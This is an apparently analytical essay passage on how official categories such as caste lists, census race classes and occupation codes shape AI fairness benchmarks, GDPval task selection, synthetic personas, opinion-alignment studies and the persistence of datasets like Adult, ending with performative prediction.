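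It is still possible to prove discrimination in France without official categories. Claire Adida, David Laitin and Marie-Anne Valfort (2010) answered job adverts with applications from two invented women with the same Senegalese surname. Employers replied positively to 21 percent of applications from Marie Diouf, whose details suggested that she was Catholic, and 8 percent of those from Khadija Diouf, whose details suggested that she was Muslim. By New York's formula, that is an impact ratio of 0.38. An auditor can also test software by submitting matching applications under different names. This is probably a cleaner test than comparing real applicants, because the applications differ only in the name.

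The method works only if the auditor can run the software, and it doesn't show what happened to real people. France's family benefits agency scores households to decide whom to check for overpayments. The campaign group La Quadrature du Net obtained the code of older versions and reported in 2023 that a low income, unemployment or an address in a poor neighbourhood raised a household's score. The next year 15 organizations challenged the system in France's highest administrative court. They could object to its treatment of poor and disabled people because it used data on income and disability. It is much harder to establish whether the system sent inspectors more often to families of North African descent, because the agency doesn't record descent.

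*Imperfect Inferences*, by Rieke, Hsu and colleagues, sets out the dispute over inferring race when nobody has recorded it. Supporters say inference lets companies find and fix discrimination. Sceptics distrust the guesses and say the numbers encourage small adjustments where something more drastic is needed. The European Union's AI Act lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, including ethnic origin, when they strictly need it to detect and correct bias. The Act supplies no list of ethnic groups, so a French provider who used this permission would have to draw one up.

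### Caste in India

India has many official categories, but borrowing the American method may still not work. Sambasivan, Arnesen and colleagues (2021), in *Re-imagining Algorithmic Fairness in India and Beyond*, interviewed 36 people and studied how Indian organizations talk about and use AI. They found that data is often unreliable for social and economic reasons, and that model builders seem to apply double standards. Suppose a whole family shares one phone registered to the husband. A lender could then equalize its errors between men and women and still know very little about the women. Sambasivan and colleagues conclude that only adapting a model's fairness to India could be "window dressing", because the people it harms are so far from those who build it.

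Several recent tests of language models try to adapt the method, and most copy an American design called BBQ. The test gives the model a short story that doesn't contain the answer to a question. For example, a Brahmin and a Dalit both apply for a job, and the question is which one is unqualified. The right answer is "unknown", and a model that keeps choosing the Dalit is relying on a stereotype. *BharatBBQ* (2025) has more than 49,000 questions of this kind in each of eight languages.

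The tests use different caste schemes. *Inspect India Evals* (2026) distinguishes Brahmin, Kshatriya, Vaishya, Shudra and Dalit, the scriptural ranking of four varnas plus the people below it. This is close to the ranking that census officials dropped after 1901, and it has the same weakness, since many castes dispute their place in it. *Inspect India Evals* also calls its bias module BharatBBQ and gives it 13 dimensions, the same number as the 2025 test, but the lists differ. The module covers tribal communities, for instance, but not sexual orientation.

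*AMBEDKAR* (2025), which proposes a way to reduce bias in a model's answers, scores named castes, including Brahmin, Bania, Kayastha, Valmiki and Chamar. It found that GPT-4o favoured castes such as Brahmins and Kayasthas over Dalit and other lower castes. Someone with the right state's lists could sort these names into the government's categories, but couldn't do the same with the varnas, the four broad classes that include Brahmin and Shudra. Colonial officials often called both the Vellalars, a landowning caste in Tamil Nadu, and the Yadavs Shudra. The Vellalars fall outside the Scheduled Caste, Scheduled Tribe and Other Backward Class lists, while many states class the Yadavs as backward. A test with a single "Shudra" group therefore can't show whether a model treats a prosperous landowning caste better than a poorer one.

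For *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?* (2025), Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo, which newer models have long since replaced, write 7,200 stories about births, weddings and deaths in four Indian states. Half the prompts asked for the characters' castes. The researchers used government lists to classify each caste as Scheduled Caste, Scheduled Tribe, Other Backward Class or General, the category for everyone else. In birth stories set in Uttar Pradesh, the General share was 54 percentage points higher than in the state's population. The smallest gap for birth stories was 34 points, in Odisha. Asking for "another" or "a different" story reduced the gap in some states and overcorrected it in others. When stories set in Odisha became more diverse, they tended to use the word "tribal" without naming a tribe, and 18.2 percent of the caste names in stories set there were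 invented.

The official categories also limited which marriages the researchers could count as inter-caste. Indians would normally call a marriage between a Brahmin and a Rajput inter-caste, but the government's marriage figures compare only the broad groups, so the researchers counted only couples that crossed between General, OBC and SC. Even so, inter-caste marriages were far more common in GPT-4 Turbo's stories than they are in India. The researchers attribute this to the model picking the bride's and groom's castes separately. If p is each group's share of the population, separate picks produce mixed couples at a rate equal to the sum of p × (1 − p) over the groups. With 25 percent General, 50 percent OBC and 25 percent SC, that is 0.19 + 0.25 + 0.19, or about 63 percent. The rates in the stories largely fit this pattern, so a high number of mixed couples is weak evidence that the model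 is free of caste bias.

The comparison with the real population is flawed because of gaps in the state's records. Seth and colleagues cite the 2011 census for each state's OBC share, but that census counted only SCs and STs separately. The OBC figures must have come from somewhere else, and any error in them also affects the General share. Even for SCs, whom the census did count, the paper gives a share of 25 percent of Indians, while the census found 16.6 percent. A ten-point error would not eliminate a 54-point gap, but it could easily create or remove the near-equality that the study reports for Rajasthan under one of its prompts.

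Tests also give conflicting results on whether models are more biased in Indian languages than in English. *BharatBBQ* found significantly more bias in Indian languages. *AmchiBias* (2026) covers groups in Goa with pairs of sentences that differ only in the group they mention, and a score of 50 percent means that the model has no preference for the stereotype. On caste, five models scored between 53.5 and 67.3 percent in English, and three of them scored between 43.6 and 51.5 percent in Konkani. The models may not be fairer in Konkani, though, because a model that barely understands the language would also score about 50 percent by guessing.

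A company testing a hiring tool against Indian law has more reason to use the state's caste categories than the scriptural ones, because job quotas and the special law against caste atrocities depend on the official lists. Its test would then have the same gaps as those categories, including the exclusion of Christian Dalits from the SC list and the lack of an official OBC count to compare its recruits with.

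## Occupation codes and census populations in language models

A company that tests a hiring tool knows who applies for its jobs, but a general-purpose language model might help a lawyer with a contract and a widow with a pension form. The model's developers therefore have to decide which kinds of work and people to prepare it for, and governments publish the most complete lists of both.

### How GDPval chose its tasks

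In September 2025 OpenAI released GDPval, a benchmark of 1,320 office tasks named after gross domestic product (GDP), the market value of what a country produces. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*, describe how they chose the tasks, using American government statistics at almost every step:

1. They kept the industries that each produced more than 5 percent of US GDP in the second quarter of 2024. Nine did, including manufacturing, real estate and health care.
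2. They assigned each occupation to the industry that employs the most people in it, using a Bureau of Labor Statistics table.
3. They removed occupations that are mostly physical. The Labor Department's O\*NET database lists the tasks in each occupation, and OpenAI's GPT-4o model marked each task as digital or not. An occupation stayed if at least 60 percent of its tasks were digital, after weighting them by relevance, importance and frequency.
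4. In each industry, they took the five remaining occupations with the highest total wages.
5. They paid professionals in those occupations to write tasks based on their own work and to match them to O\*NET's task descriptions.

This produced 44 occupations that together earn $3 trillion a year. (Nine times five is 45, but retail trade has only four, one of which is private detectives.)

The weights in step 3 can decide whether an occupation is included. Suppose a job has three digital tasks with a weight of 10 each and two physical tasks with a weight of 15 each. Sixty percent of its tasks are digital, but their weighted share is 30 ÷ 60, or 50 percent, so the job is excluded.

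This step matters most in health care. Registered nurses passed, probably because much of their O\*NET list is about recording, monitoring and consulting. Home health and personal care aides did not. The United States has about 4 million of them, earning roughly $35,000 each. Their combined pay of about $140 billion a year is over three times the total for nurse practitioners, who were included, so low total pay can't explain why the aides are missing. It is fair to leave out lifting patients, which a language model can't do, but the rule also leaves out the notes and schedules that aides write.

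Schoolteachers are also missing, most likely because two official classifications don't match. The employment table puts public school teachers in educational services, while the GDP figures count public schools' output under government. Without public schools, educational services make up only a little over 1 percent of GDP, far below the threshold, so teachers would have dropped out at the first two steps.

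Experts from the same occupation compare a model's work with a professional's without being told which is which, and the model's score is the share of comparisons it wins or ties. Each occupation has five tasks in the 220-task public set, so all 44 occupations count equally. Software developers earn around twenty times as much in total as recreation workers, but a model that failed every recreation task would lose the same 2.3 percentage points as one that failed every software task. GDP helps determine which occupations are included but has no further effect on the score.

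### Work that GDP leaves out

Marilyn Waring, a New Zealand economist, made the classic criticism of GDP in *If Women Counted* (1988). She describes Tendai, a girl in Zimbabwe who starts fetching water at four in the morning and works until nine at night, and Ben, an American serviceman who sits underground waiting for an order to fire a nuclear missile. The international rules for national accounts classed Ben as economically active and Tendai as unoccupied. Waring argued that governments therefore planned as if work like Tendai's did not exist. A 1993 revision of the rules counted carrying water as production, but cooking, cleaning and caring for one's own family still count only if someone is paid to do them.

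Economists at the US Bureau of Economic Analysis estimated that counting unpaid household work would have raised American GDP by about 26 percent in 2010. Households would then have produced about a fifth of the enlarged total (26 ÷ 126), which is four times OpenAI's threshold. They would still have failed step 4, which ranks occupations by wages, because their work is unpaid.

Some paid work is missing too. The federal wage survey covers employees of businesses and public bodies, so it omits the self-employed and people employed directly by households, such as many nannies and cleaners. In India, where around nine in ten workers are informal, a benchmark built this way from wage records would describe the work of only a small minority.

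It's less obvious how much this matters for a language model, since most unpaid care is physical and would fail step 3 anyway. But carers also do paperwork, such as appealing against insurance decisions, keeping track of medicines and applying for benefits. GDPval can test a model on a form that a medical secretary fills in, but its method can't produce the same task for a patient's daughter. Patwardhan and colleagues list physical work, tacit knowledge and communication between people among the limitations, but not unpaid work, though the abstract is more modest in the conference version (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2026), which describes the tasks as "knowledge-work tasks".

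OpenAI's method has an advantage over letting developers pick the tasks. Developers know programming and exam questions best, and OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) notes that earlier benchmarks consisted largely of these. Without a federal list of occupations, few AI researchers would have thought to test models on the work of concierges or shipping clerks.

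### Who still reports the score

OpenAI has used GDPval as a training target at least once. It trained an experimental version of GPT-5 on the benchmark's objective, and the model's score went up.

The laboratories also used GDPval scores to advertise their models. The best model in the original paper, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6 percent of the time. In December 2025, Fortune (2025) reported 70.9 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.2. When OpenAI launched GPT-5.5 in April 2026, it reported 84.9 percent for the new model, 80.3 percent for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3 percent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

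The launch announcements for the latest major releases, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* from September 2026 and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* from November, do not include GDPval results. For knowledge work, Anthropic reports AA-Briefcase, which simulates business projects lasting several weeks, and the Remote Labor Index. Both companies report AutomationBench, which is organized by company department (finance, human resources, marketing, operations, sales and support) rather than by a statistical office's categories.

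GDPval is now used mainly in versions run by others. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, runs its own version on the 220 public tasks, which cover the same 44 occupations. Models can browse the web and run programs, and a panel of judges compares their work in pairs to produce a rating. The company's *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark* ranked Claude Opus 5.5 first in November 2026 with 1866, followed by Meta's Muse Wonder Full with 1857 and the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro with 1856. The margins of error are around 25 points either way, so the three are effectively tied.

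An earlier version of this test counted towards the company's Intelligence Index, a combined score that laboratories like to quote. Artificial Analysis (2026) upgraded the test in June as part of version 4.1 of the index. OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra includes version 4.1.1, so GDPval's occupations probably still affected one of the table's scores. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 no longer includes the test, and the company reports the result separately.

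*Joules-to-GDP* (2026), a study of how much useful work AI does per unit of energy, adds 83 tasks from 36 occupations that GDPval lacked, such as bioinformatics scientists and environmental scientists. That brings the total to 80 federal occupation codes. The new tasks are not weighted by GDP, and the study's results use GDPval's original 220 tasks.

### Simulated people drawn from a census

Official statistics also influence which simulated users a language model encounters in training. Developers often train an assistant model on conversations in which another model plays the user. On its own, the user model tends to produce the same few kinds of user. Prompting it with *personas*, short descriptions of invented people, makes the users more varied.

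The chip company NVIDIA publishes a collection of about 53 million personas for seven countries and uses them to train its own Nemotron models. NVIDIA's *Designing Nemotron-Personas* describes how it makes them:

1. A program draws five personality scores for each persona, such as openness and extraversion, from a bell curve.
2. A statistical model based on census tables and other records draws an age, sex, place, education, marital status and occupation that plausibly go together, so that no three-year-old is a surgeon.
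3. A language model writes the person's cultural background, skills, hobbies and ambitions to fit these facts.
4. The language model then writes descriptions of the person as a worker, patient, traveller, cook and so on.

The categories differ by country. These are the main columns in the extended Indian version and the open American one, apart from the text the language model writes:

| | India | United States |
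|---|---|---|
| Person | sex, age, marital status | sex, age, marital status |
| Education | level, degree | level, field of bachelor's degree |
| Work | occupation | occupation |
| Place | urban or rural, district, state, country | city, state, postcode, country |
| Language | first, second, third | none |
| Religion | yes | none |
| Caste or race | none | none |

The Indian version uses the 2011 census, which has too little caste data to fill a caste column, but caste may enter the dataset anyway. According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron Personas (en_IN)*, the personas were written using names from India's electoral rolls, including 177,705 different surnames. Many Indian surnames indicate a caste, and a language model given one may invent a background to match. The dataset would then contain caste in a form that nobody can count or correct. In Seth and colleagues' caste experiment, GPT-4 Turbo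 put far too many General-category families in its stories, which suggests that the caste mix in the personas would also be inaccurate.

Other gaps in official statistics carry over into the personas more simply. NVIDIA notes in the Japanese version of its persona dataset that Japan's census has no comprehensive statistics on gender apart from biological sex. In the Indian version, a persona's first language depends on whether the underlying statistics use the census's 121 languages, which count Bhojpuri speakers under Hindi, or its 270 mother tongues. The records exist only in English and Hindi (in two scripts), so a Tamil-speaking persona has no description in Tamil.

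Even the columns that come from the census are partly guesswork. NVIDIA had Indian census figures for only 26 broad occupations, and a language model helped to divide them among some 2,900 titles from the government's 2004 classification of occupations. The census therefore determines how many personas are in each broad category, while the model influences how many of those are, say, potters or weavers. NVIDIA also assumed that occupation does not depend on a person's degree once district, age and sex are known. If one in 200 women of a certain age in a district is a doctor, only about one in 200 such personas with a medical degree will be a doctor.

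NVIDIA says that to train its Nemotron 3 Super model, it gave personas to simulated users who ask an assistant to do things with software tools, added personas to logic puzzles for variety, and joined persona records to make very long texts. It also used personas to shape ordinary chat data and requests that the model should learn to refuse. These uses mostly affect how much different kinds of examples count in the objective. A model gets more practice with users from common occupations than from rare ones, though it doesn't have to predict anyone's occupation.

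The census is a debatable guide to who uses AI assistants in India. About 31 percent of Indians lived in urban areas in 2011, so over two-thirds of personas that follow the census will be rural, while the people who use the assistants are probably much more urban. A company that wanted to satisfy its customers would match its personas to them, but NVIDIA wants models to serve a whole country, and the census is the better choice for that. However, NVIDIA's documented examples for Nemotron 3 Super name the American dataset, so Indian users of that model are getting an assistant whose training with simulated users relied largely on American personas.

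NVIDIA says that training on Japanese personas helped produce a small model that ranked first on a Japanese leaderboard. The ranking doesn't isolate the effect of the personas, because the training data also included new Japanese conversations, which would have helped regardless of which personas the simulated users had.

### Whose opinions a model reflects

Personas affect who asks the questions. Other researchers study whose answers a model gives to questions with no right answer, such as those about abortion or gun control.

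Shibani Santurkar, Esin Durmus and colleagues (2023) built OpinionQA, a set of 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center's surveys of American adults. They compared nine language models with 60 groups, which they defined by region, age, sex, education, race, religion, income, marital status, political party and a few other traits. For each question, they took the spread of a model's answers and the spread of a group's, and computed:

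similarity = 1 − distance ÷ (number of options − 1)

The distance is how far, on average, answers would have to move along the scale to turn one spread into the other. Suppose half of a group chooses the first of four options and half the second, while the model always chooses the second. Half the answers have to move one step, so the distance is 0.5. The largest possible distance on a four-option scale is 3, so the similarity is 1 − 0.5 ÷ 3, or 0.83.

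The models' opinions matched those of Americans as a whole about as badly as Democrats' and Republicans' opinions on climate change match each other. Models that developers had tuned with human feedback leaned towards the views of liberal, educated and well-off people, and people over 65 and widowed people were among the groups they matched worst. Asking a model to answer as a member of a group improved the match only slightly.

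GlobalOpinionQA, which Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic released the same year, has 2,556 questions from Pew's international surveys and the World Values Survey, and groups respondents by country. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States and some European and South American countries. When the researchers asked it to answer as someone from China or Russia would, its answers moved closer to that country's survey results but sometimes reflected stereotypes. Grouping by country also combines all Indian respondents into one distribution, even if Tamil Christians and Punjabi Sikhs answer differently.

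Both projects evaluated models without training them to match the groups. Only some of their categories are official. The US census also records age, sex, race and marital status, but not party or religion, which Pew asks about because they predict opinions well.

In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that works on public participation in technology, made public opinion a training target. They recruited about 1,000 American adults to match the population by age, gender, income and geography. The participants used an online tool called Polis to vote on rules for an AI system and could propose new ones. They cast 38,252 votes on 1,127 statements. Anthropic turned the popular statements into a constitution, a list of principles that a model uses to judge its own answers during training, and trained a small version of Claude on it.

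Demographic categories determined who took part, but Polis grouped the participants by how they voted, and here it found two camps. It scores each statement by multiplying the camps' rates of agreement. A statement that 90 percent of one camp and 30 percent of the other support scores 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. One that 60 percent of both support scores 0.36, although the average support is the same if the camps are equal in size. This favours rules that both camps can accept, whatever their members' age or income.

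The public's constitution and Anthropic's own overlapped by about half. The model trained on the public's version showed less bias than a comparison model on a test covering nine social dimensions, and did about as well at language and mathematics. The two models had similar political leanings on OpinionQA, so the public's principles didn't noticeably change which Americans' political views the model's answers resembled. Anthropic later added one principle from the project, on respecting disability rights, to the constitution it used for its Claude 3 models.

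### How well a category predicts one person's judgement

All this work assumes that knowing someone's group helps to predict what they think. Groups often differ on average, but the difference can be of little help in predicting any one person's view. Suppose 60 percent of 1,000 women and 40 percent of 1,000 men call a certain comment toxic. That gap is far too large to be chance. The overall variance of the answers is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, and the difference between the sexes accounts for 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 of it, or 4 percent. Guessing each person's answer from their sex would give the right answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for tossing a coin.

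In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Matthias Orlikowski and colleagues (2023) used a large set of toxicity ratings to test whether raters' demographics help predict how they label comments. The title refers to the mistake of inferring what an individual does from the average of their group. The researchers started with a model that learns how each rater labels comments, then added components shared by raters of the same gender, age, education or sexuality. These additions did not significantly improve its predictions. Some raters reported different demographic values at different times, so the researchers used each person's most frequent answer, or "Prefer not to say" if no answer was clearly the most frequent.

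Others have sometimes misreported this study. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024), which argues for taking raters' disagreements seriously, says the study found that race matters for predicting disagreement about hate speech, but race was not one of the study's four attributes. The 2024 paper's broader conclusion, that demographics only partly explain disagreement, doesn't depend on this mistake.

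Later studies mostly agree. Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier (2024) found that traits of this kind explained less than 10 percent of the variation in a number of existing datasets. Orlikowski and colleagues returned to the question in *Beyond Demographics* (2025), training large language models to predict individuals' ratings on five tasks from their demographic details. The models improved, but mainly by learning the habits of particular raters, and they learned very little about how demographics relate to judgements. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of the field, concludes that the effect depends on the task. Identity can matter for subjects like hate speech, but it does little to explain judgements such as whether two words are similar.

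Some evidence points the other way. *CrowdWorkSheets* (2022), a proposal for documenting who labelled a dataset, describes a collection of rated tweets on which raters overall agreed poorly (a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25, where 1 is perfect agreement). Agreement was high within many demographic groups, and those groups' ratings differed significantly from the majority's. The paper calls the analysis very preliminary, and small groups can also agree by chance.

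For premise 3, that AI objectives inherit official categories, these results matter most where a category is kept only if it improves prediction. A developer who measures the loss when predicting individual judgements will find that the demographic columns barely reduce it, and can use each rater's past answers instead. There is no similar test for GDPval's occupations, because they determined which tasks exist, and leaving out teachers doesn't raise any loss. A census persona doesn't have to describe anyone accurately either, since it is used to make the simulated users differ from one another. So official categories seem to enter language models more easily through the choice of tasks and users than through the labels.

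The results also bear on panels like the one that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project recruited. If a panel on the toxic comment were 80 percent men, 44 percent of it would call the comment toxic when the true figure is 50, a fairly small error. If instead 80 percent of Democrats and 20 percent of Republicans called it toxic, and the panel were 80 percent Democrats, the result would be 68 percent. Quotas therefore help most with the traits that most divide people on the question at hand. In the United States that is often party, which the census doesn't ask about and was not among the Anthropic panel's four quotas.

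## Why categories stay in AI objectives after the state changes them

When a state revises a category, systems built on earlier records keep the old version until someone pays to change them. Anthropic could recruit another panel and add a quota for political party, but nobody can put a new question to the people in an old dataset. The argument's fourth premise, that official categories are hard to remove, depends on how strong this lock-in is.

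A case counts as lock-in only if it meets two conditions. First, the state has revised the category, or the reason for it has gone. Second, the people responsible for the AI objective would switch if relabelling the data, retraining the model and rebuilding the test cost nothing. Categories that persist because they still work are therefore not locked in. For example, if a ministry merges river and sea fishermen in its list of occupations to save money, a company that insures boats still has good reason to price them separately, however cheap it is to relabel its records.

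Lock-in is also different from popularity. A benchmark shared by thousands of researchers may contain no outdated category, while the rubbish app with the old rule about coffee cups is locked in even if only one town uses it.

### The Adult dataset

The best-known example is Adult, a table of data on 48,842 Americans that researchers use to test whether programs treat groups fairly. Barry Becker and Ronny Kohavi gave it to an online archive at the University of California, Irvine (UCI) in April 1996. Each row lists 14 facts about one person, such as age, occupation and hours worked, and the task is to predict whether that person earned more than $50,000 a year.

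The UCI Machine Learning Repository lists the source of its *Adult* dataset (1996) only as "the 1994 Census database", although the United States held no census that year. In *Retiring Adult*, Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) matched each column against Census Bureau files and found that the data came from a 1994 supplement to the Current Population Survey, a monthly survey of about 60,000 households that also produces the official unemployment figures.

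Adult's race column has five values: White, Black, Asian-Pac-Islander, Amer-Indian-Eskimo and Other. The merged Asian and Pacific Islander class was correct when the file went online, because federal standards then had the same class. Eighteen months later, OMB's *Revisions to the Standards for the Classification of Federal Data* (1997) split it in two. (OMB is the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that sets the standards.)

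Nobody can make the same split in Adult, because the 1994 survey recorded only the merged answer. The country of birth column doesn't help much, because it puts people born in Hawaii under "United-States" and combines people born in Guam with those from the US Virgin Islands. The Pacific Islander group would also be very small. The merged class has 1,519 people, and if about 5 percent of them were Pacific Islanders, as in the 1990 census, the file contains about 75.

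Fairness researchers began using the Adult file after the split. Ding and colleagues trace the first such paper to 2009, twelve years after OMB's decision, and say its authors chose Adult partly because it included sensitive columns. By 2021, more than 300 fairness papers had used it. *Algorithmic Fairness Datasets* (2022) found Adult in 118 of the articles it surveyed, ahead of COMPAS with 81. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022) found it in 249 of 324 papers with experiments, or 77 percent.

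The Adult dataset is still in use. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (2025) found it in 48 of 95 studies, more than any other dataset. These surveys cover different sets of papers, so the lower share doesn't show that Adult is in decline. In April 2026, *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026), a study of language models and fairness, still tested on Adult by sex and by race.

### What the $50,000 cut-off does

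The Adult dataset records only whether a person earned more than $50,000, so Ding and colleagues took the actual incomes from the original survey. Their reconstruction has 49,531 people, slightly more than Adult. They could then vary the cut-off from $6,000 to about $70,000 and test whether the usual conclusions about fairness held.

In 1994 about 76 percent of Americans with an income earned less than $50,000, but 88 percent of Black people and 89 percent of women did. A program that predicted every woman earned less than $50,000 would therefore be right for 89 percent of women. A standard model trained on the Adult dataset was right for 85 percent of people overall, 91.4 percent of Black people and 92.7 percent of women, so it seemed to work best for the groups fairness researchers worry about. This was mostly because few people in those groups were high earners whom the model could miss.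 On the reconstructed data, a more flexible model correctly identified 58.0 percent of white high earners but only 46.5 percent of Black high earners.

The cut-off also affects how much accuracy a model appears to lose when it is made fairer. Ding and colleagues tested three ways of achieving demographic parity, where a model gives the same share of each group a "yes". They altered the training data, changed the penalties during training with Agarwal and colleagues' method, or gave each group its own threshold after training. Parity reduced accuracy much more with a cut-off near $25,000, about the median income, than with one near $50,000. A researcher who tests only on Adult will therefore underestimate how much accuracy parity sacrifices in decisions about typical earners.

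Two researchers chose the $50,000 line when they made the file. It wasn't an official category, and they could have drawn it anywhere. Of the locked-in choices, it has the best-documented effect on results, while the state's merged racial class has had less effect than its age suggests.

Ding and colleagues built five replacement tasks from the American Community Survey, which the Census Bureau sends to about 3.5 million households a year. The tasks are to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, has public health insurance, lives at the same address as a year ago, has a job, or takes more than 20 minutes to get to work. Each covers all fifty states and Puerto Rico from 2014 to 2018. The race column separates Asians from Pacific Islanders, as federal standards have required since 1997.

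*Retiring Adult* keeps the $50,000 threshold in its main income task so that the task can replace the older Adult dataset, though its software lets users change it. Adjusted for inflation, $50,000 in 1994 was worth about $85,000 in 2018. About 24 percent of the people in Adult are above the threshold, compared with about 37 percent in the 2018 replacement, so the same threshold now puts a different part of the population above it.

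The replacement also provides some evidence for continuing to use old data. When Ding and colleagues trained a model on 2014 data and tested it on each year to 2018, its accuracy slipped, but the gap between groups stayed almost constant. The test covered only four years, all under one classification. Location mattered far more than year. Giving each group its own threshold reduced accuracy by less than 1 percent in some states and nearly 5 percent in others. Researchers can't measure this variation with Adult, which has no column for state.

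### Why researchers keep the old file

The replacement for Adult is free and loads with a few lines of code, so cost doesn't explain why people still use Adult. Only 3 of the 324 papers in *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* used the replacement, but that survey appeared within a year of the replacement and most of its papers were older. The 2025 mapping is stronger evidence of low uptake, since its list of the nine most used datasets doesn't include the replacement either.

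Old categories stay in AI objectives in large part because researchers compare new methods with published results. A researcher who wants to show that a new method beats twenty earlier ones can use published scores on Adult, but has to run all twenty methods again on a new dataset. *Bias Mitigation for Machine Learning Classifiers* recommends using at least Adult and COMPAS to allow "a simple comparison with existing work". *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) acknowledges that the old datasets have problems, but includes them in its experiments because they are the field's de facto benchmark. It also runs three of the new tasks, using them alongside the old datasets instead of as replacements.

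That choice makes sense for each researcher, but the comparisons are less informative than they appear. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 280 experiments in 142 papers and could identify the groups compared in only 233 of the experiments. They also found that researchers often drop small groups or merge them into "other", and that these decisions change both the fairness scores and the ranking of models. As a result, two papers that both report a score on Adult may have tested on different people.

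Researchers inherit these decisions when they reuse code. IBM's toolkit AI Fairness 360 and Microsoft's Fairlearn include Adult as a standard example. By default, AI Fairness 360 reduces race to white and non-white and removes everyone with a missing entry, which cuts the file from 48,842 people to 45,222. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) uses the toolkit's versions "for reproducibility", and *Fairness Is Not Just Ethical* (2025) says that such benchmarks need no further cleaning. In tests that use this default, the old merger of Asians and Pacific Islanders can't affect the score, because both groups are counted as non-white.

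Some of these studies would meet the test for lock-in and others wouldn't. *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness* uses the Adult dataset to check a mathematical result that should hold for any two groups, so it might use Adult even if switching took no effort. A study reporting that a tool is fair by race doesn't have that reason to keep Adult.

*Bias Begins with Data* (2025) collects 44 datasets that researchers can load in the same way, to make switching between them easier. The collection would reduce the field's dependence on one old American survey, but nearly 60 percent of the datasets come from the United States, so most tests would still use American categories.

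Laws can also keep a category in use by citing a form. New York City's rule on hiring software cites the EEOC's EEO-1 form, so auditors there still count Middle Eastern and North African applicants as White, even though the 2024 federal race standards give them a separate category. A citation can also spread a revision quickly. If the EEOC changed the form, every auditor would have to change categories, whatever vendors preferred.

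The cited report could also be abolished. In July 2026 the EEOC voted 2–1 to propose ending the report, which larger companies have filed since 1966 (Greene, 2026, *Trump Administration Moves to Stop Collecting Demographic Data on U.S. Workers*). If it ends, the city will have to write its own list, or auditors will presumably keep using the categories from the discontinued form.

Dropping a category can also keep old datasets in use. A draft federal rule would remove the race question from the 2030 census, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Public Health Cost of Eliminating Race and Ethnicity Data* (2026) and Wang's *Trump officials propose sweeping changes to the census* (2026). If the Census Bureau also dropped race from its yearly surveys, anyone testing a model by race on the bureau's data would have to use old files.

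### Machine coders trained on earlier codes

There is a record of what it recently took Spain's national statistics institute to escape lock-in to an old classification. Countries have revised their classifications of economic activity in the past few years. Spain's new version, CNAE-2025, has 664 classes and replaces one from 2009. The institute wanted a program, CodIA, that would read a short description of a business and return the right class.

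When a new class merges two old ones, such as "bakeries" and "cake shops", a program can relabel every old record from a table. Splitting a class requires new data, because the old code doesn't show which new class a business belongs to. The institute therefore surveyed 110,000 businesses whose old class corresponded to several new ones, and added a question about the new codes to two large existing surveys. Together, these surveys produced about 420,000 descriptions with codes.

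CodIA was right 63 percent of the time on about 1,000 expert-checked cases, and it did very badly on rare classes. Barragán and colleagues then enlarged the training data to about 2.5 million examples by adding the classification's explanatory notes, swapping words for synonyms, and having large language models write imaginary business descriptions. Accuracy rose to 69 percent, and from 41 to 53 percent on a harder test that included questions the public had sent to the institute. Training the final model took less than ten minutes on a laptop, so nearly all the work was in producing the labels.

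Spain's government also made the new codes compulsory in every public administrative register. A national statistics office with a budget, a legal duty and businesses to question can overcome lock-in within a year or two. The Adult dataset has no such owner, and nobody can ask its anonymous respondents follow-up questions.

### When a model changes its own test data

When officials act on a model's predictions, they can change the outcomes it is supposed to predict, and new data may then not reveal that a category is out of date. Predicting the incomes in the Adult dataset can't change them, because people earned them in 1994.

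Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt gave this problem a mathematical form in "Performative Prediction" (2020). Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, D, whatever model the developers choose. Perdomo and colleagues let the source depend on the model. If θ stands for the model's adjustable numbers, D(θ) is the data that the world produces once people start using it:

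ordinary risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D

performative risk of θ = average loss of θ on data from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and the data respond only weakly to the model. *Performative Prediction* (2023), a survey by Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, covers the large literature that followed.

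Suppose an employment office classifies jobseekers as "skilled" or "unskilled". Its model predicts each person's chance of having a workshop job in a year, and the office offers training to anyone whose predicted chance is above 50 percent. Of the people who get the training, 60 percent end up in such a job, compared with 20 percent of those who don't. These rates are the same for both classes, but the model starts with a high prediction for the skilled and a low one for the unskilled.

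| Prediction | What the office does | Share who get a workshop job | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | offers training | 60% | 0.24 |
| 20% | offers nothing | 20% | 0.16 |

Both predictions come true, so they persist. The government then abolishes the distinction and the office deletes the column. The model still uses people's past jobs, and the people once classed as unskilled have held few workshop jobs, so it goes on predicting 20 percent for them. Retraining the model on new data doesn't change this, and an auditor who compares predictions with outcomes will find them exactly right. The model's squared error is lower for the people it keeps out of job training, because their outcomes are easier to predict. The office can discover the mistake only by giving job training to some people with low scores.

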